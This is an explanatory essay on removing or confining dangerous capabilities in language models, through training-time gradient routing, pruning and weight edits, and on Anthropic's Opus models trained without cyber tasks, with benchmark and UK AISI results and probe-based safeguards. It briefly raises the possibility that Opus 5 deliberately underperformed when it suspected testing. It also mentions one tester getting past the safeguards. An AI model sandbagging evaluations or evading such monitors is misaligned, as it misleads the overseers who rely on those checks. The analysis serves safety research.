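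In one test, researchers trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, a fifth of the total. When the researchers labelled only some of these, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, and it kept this advantage after they retrained each model on 64 unwanted stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it became.

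In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues tried to confine knowledge of virology to part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table shows how much the model's loss rose. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

| Text | After deleting the neurons | After repair and retraining |
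|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the neurons at first harmed general text more than virology. The removal became selective only after the model was fine-tuned for 32 steps on general text, then retrained on two biology examples to test how much of the skill came back. Even then the effect was modest. Loss on virology rose by 0.182, which means the model typically gave the correct token about 17% less probability than before, compared with 3% less on general text. Little of this rise came from the 20 routed tokens themselves, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

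### Why unlabelled text ends up in the same place

Twenty tokens can affect a whole subject because of what Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Once the designated part has learned something useful about virology, it also helps predict unlabelled virology text. This reduces the error on that text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

A small calculation (an illustration, not from the paper) shows the size of the effect. Suppose the model's output on a virology question is r + f, where f comes from the designated part and r from the rest, and the correct output is 1. Both start at 0. Each example moves the parts it is allowed to change by an amount proportional to the remaining error, 1 − r − f. If the developer has labelled a share q of the virology text, all of that text moves f, but only the unlabelled share, 1 − q, also moves r. So r grows 1 − q times as fast as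 f, and both stop when they add up to 1:

r = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

With 90% of the text labelled, r ends at 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and deleting f removes 91% of the skill. If a filter missed the same 10%, the model would learn from that text with no f to reduce the error, and r would reach 1 given enough of it.

This explanation requires the designated part to help predict unlabelled text. The researchers tested a method, DEMix, in which it cannot, because one module processes the labelled forest stories and another processes everything else, including the unlabelled forest stories. Deleting the forest module removed nothing unless they had labelled every forest story. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's activations. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

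### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and compared it with filtering on realistic text. The original version blocks signals between neurons, which also stops them from reaching earlier layers and disturbs training there. It still lets the target text change some weights outside the designated part. The refined version, *selective gradient masking*, computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

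The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they designated 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels. The model treated three groups of text differently:

| Text | Designated part during prediction | Weights that learn |
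|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | On | Designated part only |
| A tenth of the other articles | Off | All the others |
| The remaining articles | On | All |

Switching the designated part off for some articles teaches the model to work without it, so deleting it later does less damage.

Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two filters that used the same compute. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives each method's *compute penalty*, the share of training compute that an ordinary model could lose and still match the method's performance.

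| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A penalty of 95% is a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a penalty of 99% is a slowdown of about 100-fold. So masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. The filters improved general knowledge because they replaced the missing articles with more text on other subjects. On general knowledge, masking gave about 14% less effective compute than the weak filter (0.95/1.10 is 0.86).

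Performance fell much more in neighbouring subjects, where masking did better than the strict filter but far worse than the weak one. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that, at any given level of performance in these subjects, masking left the model with less biology knowledge than filtering did. That is a fair measure of selectivity, but a developer who mainly wanted to preserve performance in medicine and chemistry might still prefer the weak filter.

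Masking has a clearer advantage when the labels are bad. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left about 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, 20% of the total. After they deleted the removable part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing that number by the 144 million unlabelled tokens gives a *leakage* of 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

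The researchers also looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each language would change each part of the network with the masks off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish mainly changed the designated part and English mainly changed the rest. However, the rest received only slightly smaller updates from Spanish than from English, which seems hard to reconcile with so little leakage. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

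To test durability, they fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on a mixture that was half biology, until each predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model:

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Recovery after masking took two-thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, which was about 137 million tokens. This is good evidence that deletion removed the knowledge. Part of the resistance to relearning could have come from the model's slightly weaker general knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to roughly match it. In this comparison, masking took about as long to undo as the weak filter.

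A developer could also keep the model from before deletion and offer it to approved researchers, getting two models from one training run. With the settings above, however, that model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. The designated part was apparently too small or too isolated to learn the subject well. Looser settings reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but they also reduced the penalty after deletion to 88%, which is only about an eightfold slowdown.

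### What masking cannot confine

Masking stops text labelled as biology from changing the protected weights. But those weights still learn from all other text, and the model can use them to answer a biology question. As with filtering, a capability that depends largely on general reasoning would mostly remain after the removable part is deleted.

Confining more of the shared machinery would also weaken other skills that rely on it. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it. They claim only that routing may achieve a better trade-off.

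They also tried routing on behaviour that a model learns by practice, which is closer to cyber skill or long-term planning than an encyclopedia subject is. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but in most episodes the training procedure couldn't tell whether it had reached the diamond or the ghost. When it could, they routed the learning to separate modules for the two. Using only the diamond module then produced mostly the right behaviour. With labels for 5% of the squares, routing did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. However, the two behaviours hardly depended on each other, and the researchers note that removing a module won't generally leave coherent behaviour.

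### Code neurons in ordinary models

Routing creates a separation during training. Other researchers have looked for separate parts in models whose developers made no attempt to create them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove computer code from several open models while keeping other text. They gave each neuron a score:

score = average activation on code / average activation on other text

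A neuron with an average absolute activation of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores in case other neurons now performed the same function, and repeated this until no neurons remained.

As coding skill was removed from the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, its accuracy at predicting the next token of code fell by about 35% by the time its accuracy on other text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% by the time accuracy on other text had fallen by 20%. Accuracy on code therefore fell about seven times as much as accuracy on other text at first, but only about three times as much after that. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text, as we would expect if skills are clustered.

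The OPT models could already hardly write a working program, so the experiment removed only an ability to predict code. Pochinkov and Schoots also did not test whether the models could relearn it.

Pochinkov and Schoots's comparison of models suggests that training affects how separable skills become. OPT's developers used *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and Pythia's did not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill more widely, but code was easier to separate in OPT. They suggest that dropout makes neurons specialise. If so, a developer could use it to make skills easier to remove without labelling any text. However, the two model families also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

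### Separating arithmetic from logic

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided a network without choosing a subject area. To remove passages that the model had memorised word for word, they used the *curvature* of the loss, which is how sharply the error rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

Suppose one direction in the weights matters for all 1,000 texts in a set, with a curvature of 1 for each, and another matters for only one text, with a curvature of 50. The average curvature is 1 for the first direction and 0.05 for the second. Directions that look flat on average therefore often affect only a few texts.

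The researchers split each weight matrix into components. Each component responds to one pattern of incoming activations, j, and contributes to one pattern of output, i. They estimated its curvature as

curvature(i, j) ≈ λ(i) × μ(j)

where μ(j) is the average squared strength of the input pattern and λ(i) is the average squared gradient along the output pattern. In three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept.

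| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model's arithmetic score fell by about a third, while its logic score barely fell. In one school mathematics problem, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model, word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

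Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. Many of the facts needed for weapons work are presumably rare too, so they may be easier to remove than the reasoning that uses them. But this edit would also remove rare facts about other subjects, and someone could still supply the missing facts in the prompt. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose by 20%.

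Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring the memorised passages back, and don't claim to have removed them permanently. They also can't say whether the model got worse at arithmetic because it had memorised sums or because it calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use.

### Changing every layer at once

Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, used a blunter intervention on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its *singular values*. The researchers moved each singular value σ away from or towards the geometric mean M of them all:

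new σ = M × (σ / M)^(1 + α)

If the singular values are 1 and 4, M is 2. Setting α to 0.2 changes them to 0.87 and 4.59, and setting it to −0.2 changes them to 1.15 and 3.48. The researchers did this to two feed-forward matrices in every layer, with no further training. Large positive values of α generally lowered scores, especially on tasks that depended on language or deduction. Negative values had more varied effects, as in Llama 3.1 8B with α at −0.15:

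| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics without written reasoning (GSM8K) | 32.4% | 55.1% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 45.1% | 44.2% |
| Exams designed for people (AGIEval) | 41.9% | 39.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 49.8% | 41.2% |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7% | 32.1% |

A gain of 23 points in mathematics alongside a loss of 13 on MMLU-Pro may have little to do with mathematical skill. The prompts included an instruction not to show reasoning, and the altered model may have ignored it more often. The largest Qwen model's score on multiple-choice puzzles about schedules rose from 2.4% to 52.4%. The first score is far below what guessing would produce, which suggests that the original model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

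The researchers also picked the best value of α using the same test scores they report, which exaggerates the gains. They tried to explain the changes on all 118 subtasks with three underlying capabilities, but these accounted for only 26% of the variation. The study shows that changing the weights does not lower all scores equally, but it gives little evidence about which skills a developer could remove.

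### What one altered model adds to the correlations

Mathematics and logic scores rise together across models, partly because developers with more compute improve both. Merullo and colleagues edited a single model, which kept the developer, training text and compute constant, and found that the edit affected the two skills differently. Correlations between models could not have shown this, just as correlations between people reveal little about the structure within one person.

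A successful removal is more informative than a failed one. If researchers can lower one skill and keep another, the two do not depend entirely on the same parts of the network. If both fall, the skills may share parts, or the researchers may have removed the wrong part. When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned a smaller OPT model, the largest gap between the drop in performance on code and the drop on other text was 59.6 percentage points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. The same skills in the same model therefore looked about half as separable when the pruning targeted attention neurons.

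These experiments also provide little evidence about frontier models. The pruning and curvature studies used models with about 7 billion parameters, and the methods that separate a subject during training have been tested only at a much smaller scale. The Wikipedia model used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of Llama-2 70B. It was too weak to give meaningful results on questions about weapons, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted text. Leakage fell as their bilingual models grew, which is encouraging, but the largest had 64 million parameters. Results from models of that size can't establish whether a system capable of planning a cyberattack would keep that skill in a part its developer could delete.

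## Claude Opus models trained without cybersecurity tasks

Anthropic has tried to hold back cyber skill in its Claude Opus models, which it sells to the general public and which are far more capable than the models used to study filtering and masking. It experimented with ways to reduce cyber skill while training Opus 4.7, then left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. All three models came out between April and July 2026. Cyber skill improved anyway, and Opus 5 matched Mythos, a more powerful line of models to which Anthropic restricts access, on some tests.

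Leaving out training tasks is a milder step than filtering training text. Anthropic says it did not "deliberately" train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, presumably meaning that fine-tuning included no such exercises. The model still learned from public web text, which must include a lot about security, and ordinary programming exercises contain plenty of bugs to find. So these releases mostly show how capable a model can become at a skill when its training includes text about that skill but no tasks deliberately chosen to teach it.

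### Flat scores and a doubled one in Opus 4.7

When it announced Opus 4.7, Anthropic did not explain how it had tried to reduce the model's cyber skill or how well this had worked. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, gives the main scores from the system card, in which Anthropic judged the model's cyber skill "roughly similar" to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
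|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security exercises) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws from a description) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |
| Firefox 147, complete exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

An *exploit* is a program that uses a flaw in other software to make it do something it should not allow.

Opus 4.7 improved a lot in other areas. The Decoder reports that its accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, was 80.6%, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.6. According to thezvi, it was almost exactly on the trend line of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's index of general capability.

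These scores are weak evidence of successful decoupling, which would show up as normal general progress with flat cyber scores. Opus 4.6 was already so close to the maximum on Cybench that Opus 4.7 could hardly improve. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. On the Firefox test, partial successes doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Anthropic later gave a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, which is still well above the 22.8% for Opus 4.6.

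We can't tell whether Anthropic held back Opus 4.7's cybersecurity skill or improved its other skills more, because we don't have an otherwise identical model trained without the experiment.

### Scores from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Opus 4.8 followed on May 28. It reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in CyberGym, up from 73.1% for Opus 4.7, and the rate of complete Firefox exploits rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. Opus 5 came out on July 24. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic chose not to train either model on cyber tasks, and that Opus 5 still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general.

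Anthropic compared the two models with Mythos 5 on four main tests, all with the safeguards that normally block harmful requests switched off:

- OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic developed, has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hints about where a flaw might be. It has to find one and then see how much control over the program the flaw allows. The lowest passing grade is for causing a crash and the highest is for taking over the program's execution.
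- Firefox 147 uses an old version of the browser, without some of its defences. The model receives 50 groups of known crashes and tries to build an exploit from them, with 250 attempts in all.
- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws, since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 points for stages on the way to a complete exploit.
- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates whole operations, in which the model has to plan, choose between routes and recover from mistakes. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges.

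The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. In the first row, for example, this is (79.4 − 38.5)/(80 − 38.5), or 99%.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, exploits with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
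| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The ExploitBench averages are from runs in which the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. The counts of complete exploits also include runs without this prompting.

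Spillover was large on every test. Opus 5 gained least on CyScenarioBench, and even there it solved well over a third more than its predecessor had two months earlier.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but considerably worse at exploiting them. The evidence on finding flaws is narrower than it appears in the table, because only one of the three software tests, OSS-Fuzz, requires the model to find the flaw itself. Anthropic also cites the partial successes on the Firefox test as evidence of skill at finding flaws, but that test supplies the crashes, so a partial success is an early stage of exploitation.

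The evidence on exploitation is broader. Among Firefox attempts that reached at least partial success, Opus 4.8 completed an exploit in 22 of 172 (13%), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60%) and Mythos 5 in 221 of 225 (98%). Opus 5 reached at least partial success nearly as often as Mythos 5 but failed to complete the exploit much more often. The OSS-Fuzz counts of 4 and 13 top-scoring exploits are too small to add much, because two equally good models that produced 17 between them would split them at least this unevenly about 5% of the time.

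Improvement in skills that customers pay for, such as debugging, may explain why Opus 5 got so much better at finding security flaws. A programmer looking for the cause of a crash does much the same work as someone looking for a security flaw, and Opus 5 is considerably better at debugging than its predecessor. In one of Anthropic's examples, it found the underlying cause of a fault in a popular package manager and fixed a case that the community's repair had missed. Turning a flaw into a working attack is less like ordinary programming, and fewer customers need it. If skills are clustered, as in the modified version of Thomson's model, improvements in programming should carry over more to finding flaws than to exploiting them.

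But exploitation lagged only in comparison with Mythos 5. Leaving out cyber tasks did not keep it at the level of Opus 4.8, and it improved more over that model than finding did. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets with any success roughly doubled, while complete exploits rose sixfold on Firefox and almost fiftyfold on ExploitBench.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 might also exaggerate a small difference in general reliability, which need not have anything to do with cyber training. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and the model has to get each one right on the first try. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time will complete about 54% of its exploits, and one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete about 90%, which is close to the Firefox results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8 would have got each step right about 78% of the time.

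### Network attacks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 in three long simulated attacks on computer networks and found that they performed similarly to Mythos 5 and the older Mythos Preview. If Opus 5 were simply less reliable over many steps, it should have done worse in these simulations too.

One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company's network that the UK AI Security Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and that a newer version completed it in six. With so few attempts, the difference between eight and six could easily be chance.

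"Doing Life" is similar but adds some basic defences, and no model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average than they did. Only Mythos Preview has completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, and it did so in three of ten attempts. Opus 5 completed more steps there on average than Mythos 5.

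These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of a model substantially behind on cyberattacks. One explanation is that the simulations require different skills. The institute builds its networks with weaknesses common in real ones, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can probably make a lot of progress by noticing these and combining them in the right order, which depends more on persistence and general knowledge of computers than on writing new exploits. Opus 5 is also strong at other kinds of long tasks.

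CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation. It also tests multi-stage operations, yet Opus 5 solved 33.7% of the challenges and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. Its networks include simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker, while in the institute's simulations nobody acts on an alarm. These differences might make the challenges harder in a way that favours Mythos 5. There are also only nine challenges, so one or two on which Opus 5 did unusually badly could account for much of the gap.

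From its simulations, the institute judges only that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has gained access to them. Real companies usually have more defensive software than the simulations did, as well as people who respond to an attack. But each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects a higher limit would have improved the results.

### Level with Mythos on ordinary work

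To see whether Anthropic had decoupled cyber skill from the rest, we also need to know how Opus 5 compares in the capabilities Anthropic wanted to keep. The comparison is mostly with Fable 5, a generally available model that Anthropic describes in the same system card as Mythos 5. Anthropic reports these results:

| Test | What it involves | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench | Software engineering | Best of all models, more than double Opus 4.8 |
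| CursorBench 3.2 | Programming | Within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | Above Fable 5's best score, at just over a third of the cost |
| AutomationBench | Completing business tasks | About 1.5 times the next-best model's pass rate at the same cost |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Solving unfamiliar problems | Three times the next-best model's score |

Opus 5 also performs comparably to Mythos 5 at AI research and development. Anthropic still considers it no more capable overall than Fable 5, so the models should not be treated as equal in everything. But Opus 5 is about level or ahead at programming and operating a computer, which are the ordinary skills closest to cyberattacks.

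Leaving out cyber tasks therefore did no obvious harm to Opus 5's other skills. But nobody knows how good the model would have been if it had trained on those tasks. They might have made it even better at debugging, for example. We know only that any loss was small enough for the model to lead on several commercial tests.

### Other explanations for the gap

Opus 5 may be behind Mythos 5 at exploitation because Anthropic left cyber tasks out of its training, but the two models probably differ in many other ways. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which suggests it may be a smaller model. When Mythos Preview scored above Anthropic's usual trend in general capability, thezvi attributed this to its size. A larger model might be better at exploitation even if neither model had been trained on it.

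Neither the announcement of Opus 5 nor the cyber section of its system card says whether Mythos 5 trained on cyber tasks. If it didn't, leaving them out of Opus 5's training can't explain the gap.

Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 in biology research, although the announcement doesn't mention leaving biology tasks out of its training. On automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic has other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger, particularly on long research tasks that a model carries out by itself. In the cyber results, Opus 5 likewise does well on the early stages and falls behind on the more demanding ones. A general difference between the two models could explain both patterns, so the missing cyber tasks may not be the only reason Opus 5 lags at exploitation.

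ExploitGym, a collection of 869 real flaws that models try to turn into working exploits, points in the same direction. Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 when both have two hours per flaw but falls behind when they have six, as thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes. A model without cyber practice might run out of ideas sooner, but so might a smaller model. (The test also relies on each model to judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, which makes close comparisons less certain.)

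The UK institute's simulated attacks are the best evidence against a purely general explanation, because they are long and Opus 5 handled them about as well as the Mythos models did. That makes it more likely that Opus 5 lacks something specific to writing exploits, which cyber practice might have supplied. The evidence is mixed, and I think both explanations are partly right, but there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

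Most of the scores come from Anthropic, which designed some of the tests and has a commercial interest in showing that a model it sells widely is less dangerous than one it restricts. The institute's results, the main outside check, showed a smaller difference. Opus 5 showed some signs of suspecting that it was being tested, though fewer than some other recent models. It could in principle have deliberately underperformed for that reason, but Anthropic's monitoring found no sign of this.

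### A delay of months at most for finding flaws

Mythos Preview gives a date against which to measure the delay. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, a little over three months before Opus 5. Anthropic reported its scores on three of the same tests in May:

| Measure | Mythos Preview (April) | Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, exploits with the top score | 12 | 4 |
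| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 70.8% | 52.4% |
| ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 9.90 | 10.14 |

Opus 5 had therefore overtaken Mythos Preview at finding flaws, and slightly on ExploitBench, within a little over three months. On these measures, leaving out cyber tasks delayed the Opus line by at most that long. The line was behind Mythos Preview in general capability for part of that time, so it would presumably have been behind in cyber skill even with those tasks.

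On complete Firefox exploits, Opus 5 had still not caught up in July. We can make a rough estimate of when the Opus line would, using the logistic curve from Epoch's index. A success rate p corresponds to log(p/(1 − p)) on that scale. Opus 4.8's rate of 8.8% becomes −2.34, and Opus 5's rate of 52.4% becomes 0.10, a gain of 2.43 in 57 days. Mythos Preview's 70.8% becomes 0.89, which is another 0.79 away:

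57 × 0.79 / 2.43 ≈ 19 days

By the same arithmetic, the Opus line would reach Mythos 5's rate of 88.4% about 45 days after the release of Opus 5. The total lag behind Mythos Preview would then be roughly four months, some of which reflects the general difference between the two lines. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two points and releases don't arrive continuously, but it suggests a delay of months. A developer who wanted two more years to prepare for a dangerous skill would need a much stronger method than leaving out practice tasks.

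The next generation includes Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper complement released in September (Anthropic, 2026). If Anthropic again left out cyber tasks, Opus 5.5's score on the Firefox test would show whether the gap in exploitation lasted longer than estimated here. Cyber skills have also improved quickly in models that were not held back. No model could complete the UK institute's expert-level security exercises before April 2025, and about a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

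### Blocking what training did not prevent

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training but still had to control access to its cyber skills. Because Opus 5 sometimes comes close to Mythos 5 at these tasks, Anthropic gave it safeguards much like those on Fable 5. A probe checks the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it.

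Filters of this kind can have a far larger effect on what users can do. With an earlier version switched on, Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and the model scored zero on the Firefox test. Outside testers found the safeguards on Opus 5 difficult to get around. One company, Trajectory Labs, completed only one prohibited task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. But the skill is still in the weights, so these filters offer no protection if someone steals the model.

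Anthropic also used the filters to separate finding flaws from exploiting them more precisely than it had in training. Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code for any user, because programmers need this to make their software safer. The filters block requests to write exploits or to search for flaws in compiled programs, since attackers are more likely to be working without the source code. Anthropic expects the filters to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests are answered by default by Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and is much less skilled at exploitation.
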